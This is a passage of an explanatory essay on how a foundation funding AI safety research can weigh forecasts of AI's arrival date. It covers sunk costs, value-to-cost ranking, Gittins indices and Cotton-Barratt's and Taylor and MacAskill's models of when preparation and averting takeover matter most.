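Roberts and Weitzman go on to a version with very many small stages and constant review. Let C be the expected cost of finishing and μ the current estimate of the benefit. The funder should continue if

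C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a bell-curve variable with an average of zero and the same spread as the uncertain benefit, and the right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases in which it is at least μ. With no uncertainty, the formula reduces to the ordinary test of benefit against cost. For a project that costs 90 and is worth 80 on average, it recommends starting if the standard deviation of the benefit (the usual measure of spread) is above about 31. If the standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the cost, the project can be worth starting even when its average benefit is slightly below zero. That sounds absurd until one thinks of oil exploration. A company may expect to lose money by drilling a field and still be right to pay for a cheap seismic survey, because it will drill only if the survey looks good.

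Weitzman and colleagues used the formula to decide whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. In 1980 they estimated that the fuel would cost $44 a barrel, when oil cost $30. They assumed that $10 billion in subsidies would pay for three to five full-sized plants and resolve most of the uncertainty about cost. On their figures, the programme was worth starting even if the fuel was expected to cost more than oil in 1990, as long as the expected gap was no more than $11 a barrel. The gap therefore had to shrink by at least $3 from its 1980 level of $14. They thought rising oil prices could plausibly achieve this, so they recommended going ahead. They also recommended stopping the programme if the outlook did not improve for some time, because less uncertainty would remain to justify the spending.

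Their model doesn't cover the best timing and speed of the work. This is a serious gap for early action, because the technology may arrive before the last stage is done. The project in the table above would not be worth starting if the chance of the technology arriving first were more than about 8%. If the funder can't withdraw once the work has begun, because of a contract or because a minister would lose face, the all-or-nothing test is the correct one.

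### Spending more as a deadline nears

Rötzer (2015), in *Now Or Never*, shows that it can be rational for a team to spend little on a project for years and then spend heavily near the end, even though this looks like an inability to accept a loss. He models a firm that earns 3,000 if it finishes a research project within 20 units of time and nothing if it is late. At each moment the firm can abandon the project, pay 5 per unit of time to keep it alive, or pay 505 to work on it at full speed. The expected cost of finishing moves up and down at random, so a firm that waits may be able to finish the project for less.

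With plenty of time left, the firm should work at full speed only if the expected remaining cost is below about 1,934. Between that figure and 4,481, it should keep the project alive and wait for better news. As the deadline approaches, the lower threshold first rises to about 2,361, because waiting loses value faster than the project does, and then falls, because too little time is left to finish. For a while, the firm should continue at full speed even when it can finish in time only if costs happen to fall.

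Rötzer's method works backwards from the deadline and counts only what can still happen, so none of these results come from wanting to rescue past spending. His exact figures come from one numerical example, but the reasoning carries over to uncertain arrival dates. When the forecast arrival date moves closer, waiting becomes less valuable, and a foundation may be right to speed up a project it had left idling. An outsider can't tell from the amount it spends whether this is good judgement or a sunk-cost error.

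### Recognising the error

The reasons people give are better evidence of the sunk-cost error. A director is probably making it if they defend a project by citing what it has already cost and can't say what the next payment will buy. The same is true if they set a condition for stopping, saw it met, and then changed the condition without new evidence. A useful test is to imagine that another organisation offers the foundation the same half-finished project for free. If the foundation wouldn't accept it and pay the remaining cost, it shouldn't continue its own.

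Researchers have studied the sunk-cost error for decades, mostly by asking people what they would do in made-up situations. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined about a hundred measurements in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*. When people decided whether to continue a project, past spending shifted them towards continuing by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. This is a moderate effect, with the typical person who has money sunk in a project keener to continue than roughly two-thirds of people who have none. The effect was larger when a long time had passed since the first investment, which is worrying for programmes that may run for decades. Familiarity with economics did not reliably reduce it. Results varied widely, however, and in one computer treasure hunt that Roth and colleagues mention, most players ignored what they had spent.

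The sunk cost bias can reverse when real money is at stake. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found that people who had invested more in the first stage of an experiment were less likely to pay for the second. They found the usual bias towards continuing when they used hypothetical scenarios. A foundation that has just lost a lot of money may therefore need to guard against quitting too early as well as too late.

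The standard sunk cost scenarios don't seem to measure one consistent habit. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) reports two experiments with 395 people in which answers to different scenarios were only weakly related. Reliability ranged from 0.14 to 0.57, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. A funder could not use such questions to identify staff who are prone to the error. Some of the underlying effects do hold up, however. In *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three older studies of people's reluctance to appear wasteful and got the original result in two. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing good effort after bad* that past effort can influence decisions in a similar way to past spending.

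The best evidence from real organisations is about company takeovers. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studies deals in which the buyer agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between the agreement and completion, the buyer paid more in dollars, for reasons that had nothing to do with the company it was buying. Across all the deals, Guenzel estimates that a rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these chance cost changes made firms 8–9% less likely to sell the acquired business later. The effect shrank by 30–50% once the chief executive who had made the deal left.

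Guenzel also checked deals in which the price was fixed in dollars, so that a rise in the market did not change the cost, and found no such effect, which makes it hard to explain the result by market conditions alone. Takeovers are very different from safety research, but the finding about chief executives suggests that an easy precaution would be to have someone who did not approve the original grant decide whether to renew it.

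### When past spending does matter

Past spending can carry information, so it would be a mistake to discard a project's records when disregarding its sunk costs. A buyer ordinarily pays more because it expects more, so its later decision to keep the purchase may reflect good evidence. Guenzel therefore had to use chance changes in cost. An outsider deciding whether to co-fund a programme can reasonably take a large past investment as a sign that somebody well informed believed in it. The foundation that made the investment already knows its reasons, so it learns nothing from the total.

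Past work can also change future costs. A team that has finished stage one may do stage two faster than newcomers could, which lowers the remaining cost. An overrun can suggest higher costs ahead. If stage one of the opening example had cost 90 instead of 60, the foundation should suspect that stage two will cost 45 instead of 30. Finishing would still be worthwhile for a result worth 80, but not for one worth 40. In each case, the foundation should count the information once, in its estimate of what is still to come, without adding the past spending again.

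A foundation may have less money left after an expensive first stage. Roberts and Weitzman acknowledge that sunk costs can affect the right choice if the decision-maker's willingness to take risks depends on wealth. This matters most to a small funder, which might have to close after another loss.

Keeping commitments also has value, because researchers who see a foundation cancel grants halfway will hesitate to leave secure jobs for its next programme. Suppose finishing a project costs 30 and the result is worth only 25, but cancelling would add 10 to the cost of recruiting people later. The foundation should finish, because the full benefit is 35. The 10 is a future cost that depends on what the foundation promised, so it would be the same if the project had cost half as much so far. It is also easy to exaggerate, because a director may mistake a wish not to look foolish for concern about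 the foundation's reputation, and saving the director from embarrassment does not benefit the foundation.

Promises reduce the freedom to stop, and that freedom may have been the main reason to start. A foundation can make promises and still keep much of that freedom by stating the stopping conditions in the grant. It could promise to pay for stage two if stage one reaches a stated result, or to fund a monitoring network but reserve the right to stop, with a year's notice, if the hazard rate falls below 4% and nobody expects it to rise again. The researchers would then know the terms they were accepting, and the foundation could stop without breaking its word.

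## Why the arrival date matters even when projects are ranked by value per unit of cost

A foundation with a fixed budget might decide that it doesn't need to estimate when the technology will arrive. It will spend the money on something, so it should fund the projects with the highest value-to-cost ratios until the money runs out. If a later arrival would double both a project's value and its cost, the project's ratio and its place in the ranking would stay the same.

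The budgeting half of this argument is a standard result. *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) illustrates it with an agency that has 70 units to spend on five projects, relabelled here in order of value per unit of cost.

| Project | Net benefit | Cost | Ratio | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | all |
| B | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | all |
| C | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | two-thirds |
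| D | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | none |
| E | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | none |

The agency gets a benefit of 180, the most it can get by spending 70. Project C gets the last unit of money, so its ratio of 2.0 is the cutoff. A new proposal needs a higher ratio to get funded.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser assume that the projects are independent, that the agency can fund any fraction of a project, and that half the money always buys half the benefit. If the agency could fund only whole projects, the best total would be 160, and one way to reach it would be to fund B and C and reject A, even though A has the best ratio.

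The arrival date doesn't affect the ranking if each project's ratio of value to cost is the same whenever the technology arrives. Suppose a hypothetical programme trains inspectors at a cost of 10 a year until the technology arrives, and each year's class will prevent 30 of harm. The programme costs 20 and is worth 60 if the technology arrives in two years, and costs 180 and is worth 540 if it arrives in eighteen. The ratio is 3 in both cases, so it doesn't depend on how likely each arrival date is.

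The projects also stay in the same order under a weaker condition, which is that a change of date multiplies every project's value by one factor and every project's cost by another. Every ratio of value to cost then changes by the same proportion. For example, two three-year research projects might lose the same share of their value if the technology arrives early. The foundation could then rank them without a forecast, but it would still need one to decide whether either is better than keeping the money.

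### Paying whether or not the benefit comes

Most early action fails both conditions, because the foundation pays in every case and benefits only in some. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick project costs 10 and produces 30 units of value within weeks. A ten-year project also costs 10, paid at the start, and produces 50 if it finishes before the technology arrives and nothing otherwise. Without any risk of early arrival, the quick project's value per unit of cost is 3 and the long project's is 5. If the chance of arrival within ten years is p, the long project's ratio falls to 5 × (1 − p), so the quick project ranks higher when p is above 40%.

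The forecasts discussed earlier fall on both sides of that threshold. The curve fitted to Ord's forecast gives about a 43% chance of arrival within ten years, which cuts the long project's ratio to about 2.9. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's answers give about a 16% chance, and the ratio is then 4.2. The foundation's choice of project therefore depends on which forecast it adopts.

The ranking also depends on the payment terms. Paying for the long project in ten yearly instalments that stop at arrival would cut its expected cost on Ord's numbers to about 8, if the 43% chance of arrival is spread evenly over the ten years. That would raise its ratio to about 3.5 and rank it ahead again.

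### Costs that run until arrival

Some costs continue until the technology arrives. Suppose an emergency team costs 10 a year and is worth 100 if it is in place at arrival, and the technology is equally likely to arrive after 2 or 18 years (these figures are also invented). The ratio of value to cost is 100/20, or 5, if the technology arrives early, and 100/180, or about 0.56, if it arrives late. These ratios average about 2.8, but the expected value and expected cost are both 100, so expected value over expected cost is only 1.0.

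For a budget, the right figure is 1.0. If the foundation supports a hundred such teams, each preparing for a different technology with its own arrival date, about fifty will finish after two years, at a total cost of 1,000. The other fifty will run for eighteen years and cost 9,000. The foundation will spend 10,000 and receive 10,000 of benefit. The average of 2.8 gives every team equal weight, although the slow ones use 90% of the money. Weighting each ratio by its share of the spending also gives 1.0 (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56).

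A foundation that used a ratio of 2.8 would choose these teams over a project whose ratio is known to be 2, and would get half as much value for its money as that project would have provided.

Medical researchers have used both methods to estimate what a treatment costs per unit of health. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) shows that dividing the average cost by the average effect follows directly from the theory of cost-effectiveness analysis and is more consistent than averaging the ratios. For example, averaging ratios makes the emergency team look excellent when the foundation calculates benefit per unit of cost, but barely worthwhile when it calculates cost per unit of benefit, which is either 0.2 or 1.8 and averages 1.0. Dividing the two expected values gives 1.0 both ways.

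The error can be much larger than in this example. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, an EA Forum post, describes a project with a 4.8% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 95.2% chance of saving one. If the project's cost is fixed, averaging the cost per life over the two cases gives a figure about 47 times as high as dividing the cost by the expected number of lives saved. The post mentions policy work as a field where the two methods might differ by orders of magnitude, and much early action is policy work. Averaging ratios can also make a harmful project look worthwhile. If a project is equally likely to produce 10 units of benefit at a cost of 1 or 50 units of harm at a cost of 50, its average ratio of benefit to cost is 4.5, but its expected benefit is −20.

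Averaging the ratios of value to cost gives the right answer when the grant is a fixed sum. Suppose the foundation gives 100 to a group that trains inspectors, and the price per inspector is equally likely to turn out to be 5 or 20. The grant pays for either 20 inspectors or 5, an average of 12.5. Expected inspectors divided by expected cost is also 12.5 per 100, because the cost is 100 in both cases. The emergency team is different because the foundation has promised to keep paying however long the wait lasts, so the cost varies.

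If all hundred teams were preparing for the same technology, their costs would not average out. The foundation would spend either 2,000 or 18,000 for its 10,000 of benefit. The ratio of 1.0 would still be the right guide as long as a unit of money left over after an early arrival was worth as much as a unit spent during a long wait, which may not be true. If the foundation had to set aside 180 for each team at the start, and any money left at arrival became worthless, each team would effectively cost 180 whether the technology arrived early or late, and the ratio would fall to about 0.56.

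### Keeping the money for a later year

A foundation that can save also has to compare this year's projects with what the same money, plus interest, could fund later.

Suppose the best project available now yields 3 units of benefit per unit of cost, and the foundation expects the best one in ten years to yield 2. At 7% growth, one unit of money becomes 1.97 units in ten years, enough to buy 3.93 units of benefit, so waiting is better if the technology is sure not to arrive first. But if there is a 30% chance that it arrives first and leaves nothing useful to fund, the expected benefit of waiting is 0.7 × 3.93, or 2.75, and the foundation should spend now.

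The break-even chance p is the one at which both options are worth the same:

3 = 2 × 1.07¹⁰ × (1 − p), so p = 1 − 3/3.93 = about 24%

That corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 2.7% a year. The general formula is

p = 1 − (ratio now) / (ratio later × growth factor)

| Growth rate | Benefit from waiting if arrival cannot come first | Break-even chance of arrival within ten years |
|---|---|---|
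| 3% | 2.7 | none: spend now in any case |
| 5% | 3.3 | about 8% |
| 7% | 3.9 | about 24% |
| 10% | 5.2 | about 42% |

Assuming 7% growth, waiting is worth 3.3 if the chance of arrival within ten years is 16%, as the panel estimates, so the foundation should wait. Ord's estimate of 43% lowers the value of waiting to 2.2, in which case the foundation should spend now.

Today's figure of 3 is an expected value over all possible arrival dates. The later figure of 2 should be what a project is worth in year ten *if the technology has not arrived by then*, because multiplying by 0.7 already accounts for the chance that it arrives earlier.

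The break-even chance is also sensitive to what money can do after arrival. If the foundation could still spend its savings at a ratio of 1 in year ten, perhaps on relief for people the technology has harmed, the break-even chance would rise from 24% to about 47%. So someone who expects money to remain useful after arrival can rationally save in the face of a risk that would make others spend everything. (A foundation can also spend some now and some later, which calls for a full spending schedule.)

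### Projects that exclude each other

Sometimes the foundation can choose only one version of a project. Suppose a government office for responding to the technology could be small, costing 10 and worth 40, or large, costing 50 and worth 120 (invented figures). The small office yields 4 units of value per unit of cost, and the large one yields 2.4. The large office may still be the better choice, because spending the extra 40 adds 80 in value, or 2 per unit of cost, and that may be more than the money could achieve elsewhere.

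The usual alternative is *net value*, or benefit minus cost, which favours the large office by 70 to 30. But net value treats a unit of money as worth one unit of benefit, and money is worth more than that when good projects are competing for a limited budget. Weinstein and Zeckhauser show how to combine the two measures. If the agency multiplies each project's cost by the cutoff ratio and funds the projects whose benefit exceeds the result, it selects the same projects as it would by ranking the ratios. With their cutoff of 2, projects A and B each come out 20 ahead, C breaks even, and D and E fall short.

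We can use the same charge to choose between the offices. At a cutoff of 1.5, the large office is better, because it is worth 120 − 1.5 × 50 = 45 and the small one is worth 40 − 1.5 × 10 = 25. At a cutoff of 2.5, the small office is better, because it is worth 15 and the large one is worth −5. Ranking by the ratio alone would put the small office first at both cutoffs, and ranking by net value alone would put the large one first.

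The arrival date affects this choice in two ways. First, a large office takes longer to set up, so the technology may arrive before it is ready. A 25% chance of that reduces the large office's expected value from 120 to 90. At a cutoff of 1.5, it is then worth only 15, which is less than the small office. Second, the date changes the cutoff itself, because the cutoff depends on what else the money could do, including in later years. In the previous example, saved money was worth 3.3 per unit on the panel's forecast. At that cutoff, the small office is worth 7 and the large one −45.

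Health economists have also looked for an alternative to ratios when the inputs are uncertain. *Net Health Benefits*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, argues that confidence intervals around cost-effectiveness ratios are inappropriate in many situations, and proposes a framework based, as its title suggests, on net benefit.

Size also matters when a project needs a minimum amount of money to achieve much. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns*, study projects in which each extra unit of money at first adds more than the one before, and later adds less. They think this is common when the result is a probability, such as the chance that a research project succeeds. If the total budget is small enough, it is best to put all of it into one project. A funder who gave a little to every project with a good ratio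 of value to cost might give none of them enough to work.

### Projects that finish sooner

A research team can usually do only one project at a time, so a project uses up the team's time as well as its money. Suppose a team can choose between a one-year project worth 30 and a five-year project worth 180, both costing 10 a year. The five-year project has more value per unit of cost, 3.6 against 3, and more value per year, 36 against 30.

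If we add a constant hazard rate of 20%, and a result is worth nothing if the technology arrives first, the long project has about a one-in-three chance of finishing in time. Its expected value at the start is 59, and the short project's is 24. The long project is still worth more than twice as much, but the short one frees the team after a year. If there is always another short project to start, the team can expect to produce 120 before the technology arrives, compared with about 88 from a series of long projects.

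The foundation can see this from the projects themselves by dividing each one's expected value by the number of years the team can expect to spend on it before the technology arrives. For the short project, this ratio is 24/1 = 24. The team will work the later years of the long project only if the technology has not yet arrived, so the expected time is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.41 = 3.36 years, and the ratio is 59/3.36, or about 17.5. At a hazard rate of 3%, the ratios are 29.1 for the short project and 32.8 for the long one, so the long project ranks higher.

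Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, derives this rule by swapping two neighbouring jobs. Let job 1 take t₁ years and bring a reward of r₁ on completion, and let job 2 take t₂ years and bring r₂. Each year of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor β. If the only reason to discount is the chance of arrival, β is 1 minus the hazard rate. Doing job 1 first is better if

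r₁β^t₁ + r₂β^(t₁+t₂) > r₂β^t₂ + r₁β^(t₁+t₂)

Rearranging puts each job on its own side:

r₁β^t₁ / (1 − β^t₁) > r₂β^t₂ / (1 − β^t₂)

So the team can score each job without looking at the others, then do the jobs in order of score. Multiplying the scores by 1 − β gives the yearly figures of 24 and 17.5.

### The Gittins index

Real projects have uncertain lengths and rewards. A team learns as it works, and may drop a project and return to it later. Statisticians call the general problem of choosing what to work on next the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play next. Many thought it could not be solved. John Gittins and D. M. Jones presented a solution at a meeting in Budapest in 1972, and Gittins gave a unified account of it in 1979, with applications to scheduling, clinical trials and search.

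Each project gets a score, now called the *Gittins index*, which is the best attainable discounted reward per unit of discounted time:

G = max over τ of E[sum of βᵗ × rₜ before τ] / E[sum of βᵗ before τ]

Here rₜ is the reward in year t, E is the expected value, and τ is a rule for when to stop that can use only what the team knows by then. The best plan is to always work on the project with the highest current index. Like expected value over expected cost, the formula divides one expectation by another, and for the same reason, but with the team's time in place of cost.

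Suppose the team has another option that starts with a one-year pilot. The pilot succeeds half the time, and a second year of work then gives a result worth 100. If the pilot fails, the idea is worthless and the team stops.

| Project | Index at a 3% hazard rate | Index at a 20% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| One year, worth 30 | 29.1 | 24.0 |
| Pilot, then possibly 100 | 31.7 | 22.9 |
| Five years, worth 180 | 32.8 | 17.5 |

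At a hazard rate of 20%, the pilot's expected reward is 0.5 × 100 × 0.64 = 32 and its expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 years, so its index is 22.9. If the team had to commit to both years, the index would be 17.8. If the pilot succeeds, the index rises to 80, and the team should finish the work before doing anything else. The change in the hazard rate reverses the table's entire ranking.

An index of 22.9 means that the team would be indifferent between starting the pilot and doing other work that yields a guaranteed 22.9 a year. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) treat this comparison of an uncertain option with an equivalent certain one as the main idea, useful even in problems that the theorem doesn't cover.

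*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives an intuitive proof that the index is optimal. In the proof, a gambler pays a yearly fee to work on a project, set as high as possible without making the project a losing bet. If bad news would make the gambler quit, the fee falls just enough to prevent it. No strategy can then make an expected profit, so a plan's expected rewards can't exceed the expected fees. Because a project's fee never rises, paying the highest fees first gives the largest discounted total of fees. Always choosing the project with the highest index does this and also breaks even, so no other plan can have higher expected rewards.

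The index also includes the value of learning. Weber's lecture compares two drugs, one with only a few trials and one with more. With β = 0.9, the less-tested drug has an index of 0.5163 and the other 0.5156, although the better-tested drug has the higher estimated success rate. The doctor should try the less-tested drug next because its trials are more informative. If the technology is likely to arrive soon, β is lower and there is less time to use what we learn from a trial, so learning adds less to the index of unfamiliar work.

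Sometimes a foundation needs just one of several approaches to succeed. In *A profitability index for alternative research projects*, Glazebrook (1976) shows that choosing approaches by an index minimises the expected cost of reaching a success. Scully and Terenin describe a version that minimises time, in which each approach gets the deadline with the lowest ratio of expected time spent to the chance of success by that deadline. Suppose one approach has a 40% chance of succeeding after a year and otherwise takes ten years, while another always takes four. The risky approach takes 6.4 years on average if run to the end, so it looks worse. But with a one-year deadline its ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5 years per success, which beats four. Trying it for a year, then switching if it hasn't succeeded, gives an expected time to success of 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 years.

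In another of Scully and Terenin's examples, the options exclude each other and cost money to inspect. Someone already has an option worth 10 and can pay 1 to inspect either of two others. One has an even chance of being worth 14, the other has a one-in-five chance of being worth 18, and each is otherwise worth nothing. If only one inspection were possible, it would be better to inspect the option that might be worth 14, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But a failed inspection leaves the remaining options open, and the best plan starts with the option that might be worth 18. An option's index is the value an existing option would need for the inspection not to be worth its cost, and it is 13 for this option and 12 for the other. Starting with the higher index gives an expected value of 11.4 after inspection costs, against 11.3 for the reverse order. The difference is small, but it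 shows that a project can belong first because of how good it might be.

### Where the index stops being exact

The theorem requires that a project stay unchanged while nobody works on it. Early action rarely meets this condition, because idle work can become obsolete. Models in which idle projects keep changing are called *restless* bandits. *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation* covers these models. Finding the best plan for them is generally intractable.

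The hazard rate also has to be constant, and this may be the more serious problem. At a constant hazard rate of 20%, the average wait is five years, and the team should do the one-year project before the five-year one. If the team instead knows that the technology will arrive just over five years from now, the wait is about the same, but the team should do the five-year project, which would bring 180, because five one-year projects would bring only 150.

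*Gittins-index heuristics for research planning* (1995) lists other features of research that the original framework leaves out, such as tasks that must be done in a certain order and tasks that affect one another. Projects may also need different amounts of money or staff. *A generalised gittins index for a class of multi-armed bandits* extends the index to measure reward per unit of resource consumed. A rule based on this index isn't exactly optimal, but it performs strongly in numerical tests. Scully and Terenin report the same for several other problems that the theorem doesn't cover. A foundation can reasonably use the index to rank its teams' projects, as long as it recalculates when the hazard rate or the field changes.

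### When the date can be ignored

A foundation comparing two projects can leave the date out if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Would arrival in any given year remove the same share of both projects' value?
2. Would it change both projects' costs by the same share?
3. Does the foundation have to spend the money this year?
4. Can it fund both projects, or any part of each, or do they cost the same?
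5. Would they occupy the same people for the same length of time?

The arrival date can usually be ignored when comparing two research groups that apply for identical three-year grants from a budget that lapses in December. It matters for several reasons when comparing a two-month policy paper with a ten-year training programme.

If any answer is no, the foundation should calculate each project's expected benefit minus the cutoff ratio times its expected cost, under both the earliest and the latest arrival distribution it takes seriously. If the same project has the highest result under both distributions at the same cutoff, it will also have the highest result under any mixture of the two, so the foundation can choose it without deciding when the technology will arrive.

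## Preparing for an early or a late arrival

For a foundation that funds AI safety research, comparing two proposals is easier than deciding what kind to ask for. Research meant for AI that arrives in three years can study today's systems, and has to be useful to today's companies and governments. Research meant for AI that arrives in thirty years might begin by training students. Few projects suit both cases, so the foundation has to choose which arrival to prepare for, or how to divide its money between them.

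Preparing for the less likely arrival date can be the better choice if the work would do more good in that case. Suppose, as an invented example, that a late arrival is four times as likely as an early one, but a unit of work does ten times as much good if the technology arrives early. Preparing for an early arrival then does 10/4 = 2.5 times as much good in expectation as preparing for a late one. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to which dates are likely than to which dates they can do the most about.

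### Why work is worth more where there is less of it

If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe. Cotton-Barratt (2015) built a model on this observation in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

The model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose that solving it could take anything from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years (invented figures), and that each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the answer. There are four steps, so each has a 25% chance. Raising the total effort from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same 25 points but takes ten times as much work. In other words, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort:

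chance of success = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

Here x is the total effort, and a and b are the least and the most effort the problem could need. The gain from one more unit of effort is the slope of this curve, 1/(x × ln(b/a)), which is proportional to 1/x. One more researcher-year adds about 0.011 percentage points if the total will be 1,000, and a tenth of that if the total will be 10,000. The total includes all work done by the arrival date, including work by people who have not started yet.

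Cotton-Barratt compares AI of roughly human level that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with AI that arrives "later", 20 to 70 years away. The value of a little extra work on the soon problem, divided by the value of the same work on the later problem, is

(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

where p is the probability of each arrival, n is how relevant present work will be to it, and r is the total effort it will have received. Present work is usually more relevant to a soon arrival, because people can see more clearly what will be useful. The formula leaves out ln(b/a), the range of possible difficulty, because it makes little difference. Even if one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the answer changes only by a factor of two.

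Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute:

| Factor | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon over later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon over later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources, later over soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later over soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

The model multiplies the values in the first three rows. The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on preparing for an early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on preparing for a late one, even though an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

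A handful of colleagues guessed these figures in 2015. The product of the lowest estimates is 0.12, and the product of the highest is 153. Cotton-Barratt points out that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

The factor of 10 for total resources needs particular care because the result depends on the average of 1/r, which is not the same as one divided by the average of r. Suppose the later problem is equally likely to receive 2 or 18 times as much work as the soon problem. The average of r is 10, but the average of 1/r is about 0.28, which corresponds to a factor of 3.6. The result then falls from 3.3 to 1.2. A funder who thinks interest in the problem might fade should therefore use a lower figure than the average forecast.

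The conclusions also depend on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could change them substantially. If the gain from another unit of work fell with the square root of total effort, the factor of 10 would become about 3.2 and the two kinds of work would be worth almost the same. With no diminishing returns, the result would be 0.33, in favour of the later problem.

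### When work attracts more work

The direct-work model assumes that a grant today has no effect on how much work other people do. But grants often bring in researchers who then train others. Cotton-Barratt's growth model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that the total work on each problem grows exponentially from what people have already done.

Suppose researchers have completed 100 units of work and the total doubles every five years. One extra unit now raises the total from 400 to 404 in ten years' time, or from 6,400 to 6,464 in thirty. Either way the total is 1% higher, and a 1% increase adds the same amount to a logarithm whatever its starting point. The extra unit therefore improves the chance of success equally whether the technology arrives in ten years or in thirty. Its value depends only on the probability of each arrival and on how large a share of the existing work one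 unit represents:

(p_S / p_L) × (h_L / h_S)

where h is the work already done. The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem was worth about one and a half times as much.

Real growth would level off at some point, and some of it would have happened without the grant. Correcting for either would favor the soon problem. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models and concludes that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project for one arrival is often better than a typical project for the other. If a foundation funds work for a late arrival, the growth model suggests looking for work that draws more people into the field.

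### The same models with present-day forecasts

Ord gives at least a 50% chance of arrival within twenty years and at most a 40% chance of arrival between twenty and seventy years from now. The ratio of the first probability to the second is therefore at least 1.25, compared with 0.22 in 2015.

The table shows the results of rerunning both models with new probabilities and the other factors left at their 2015 medians. In the last two rows, "soon" instead means within five years, and "later" means five to thirty years away. Ord's probabilities in the five-year row come from the curve fitted earlier to his forecast.

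| Source of the probabilities | Boundary | Soon over later | Direct-work model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate in 2015 | 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 20 years | 0.7 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Ord | 20 years | at least 1.25 | at least 19 | at least 3.8 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 5 years | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Ord | 5 years | 0.36 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

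With the original twenty-year boundary, preparing for early arrival is now the better choice in both models, whichever forecast the foundation uses. Few people would dispute that. With a five-year boundary, which is closer to what people now argue about, the results are much as they were in 2015. Preparing for early arrival is better in the direct-work model and about even or slightly worse in the growth model.

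The other factors have surely changed too. In 2015 the field was small, and less than half of its work was on early arrival. If specialists have since put more effort into early than late arrival, the factor for past work should be below 1 instead of 3, and the growth model would favour late arrival in both five-year rows.

A funder can also replace the 10 for total resources with its own estimate. If the total work on AI safety grows by a steady percentage each year, an arrival in fifteen years instead of three allows twelve more years of growth. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the field's people and much of its money, at 10–25% a year. Twelve years at those rates would multiply the total by between 3 and 15. With Ord's five-year ratio, the direct-work model then favours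 early arrival by a factor of between 1.7 and 7.8. Governments and companies may join in far greater numbers later, which would raise this factor.

### How good the future is if the risk is averted

Cotton-Barratt counts averting a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever it happens. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought note, argue that it isn't. Preventing AI from taking over is worth more if the world that survives is likely to go well:

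value of preventing takeover = reduction in the risk × value of the future without a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They assume that nearly all of the future's value depends on reaching something close to the best possible outcome, and they estimate that value for each date by multiplying the chances of avoiding four ways of falling short. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate and then MacAskill's.

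| Chance of each, given no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group (under 20 people) controls nearly everything | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| People reflect well on their values and manage to cooperate | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
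| Value of the future, as published | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Both authors rate 2035 highest. Taylor's figures make the future worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and MacAskill's make it worth 54% more. Compared with 2045, the advantage of 2035 is 93% for Taylor and 58% for MacAskill. (Taylor's four estimates for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would reduce the 93% to about 75%.)

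A very early arrival does worse in these estimates mainly because sudden progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Taylor puts the risk of a coup if the United States dominates AI at 22% for a 2027 arrival and 7% for a 2045 arrival. A late arrival does worse mainly because the authors expect China to have caught up by then. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead over everyone else in the earliest scenario and 50% in the latest, partly because China may learn to make advanced chips and can expand its industry quickly. Someone who expects the United States to keep its lead would have much less reason to rate a 2045 arrival as worse.

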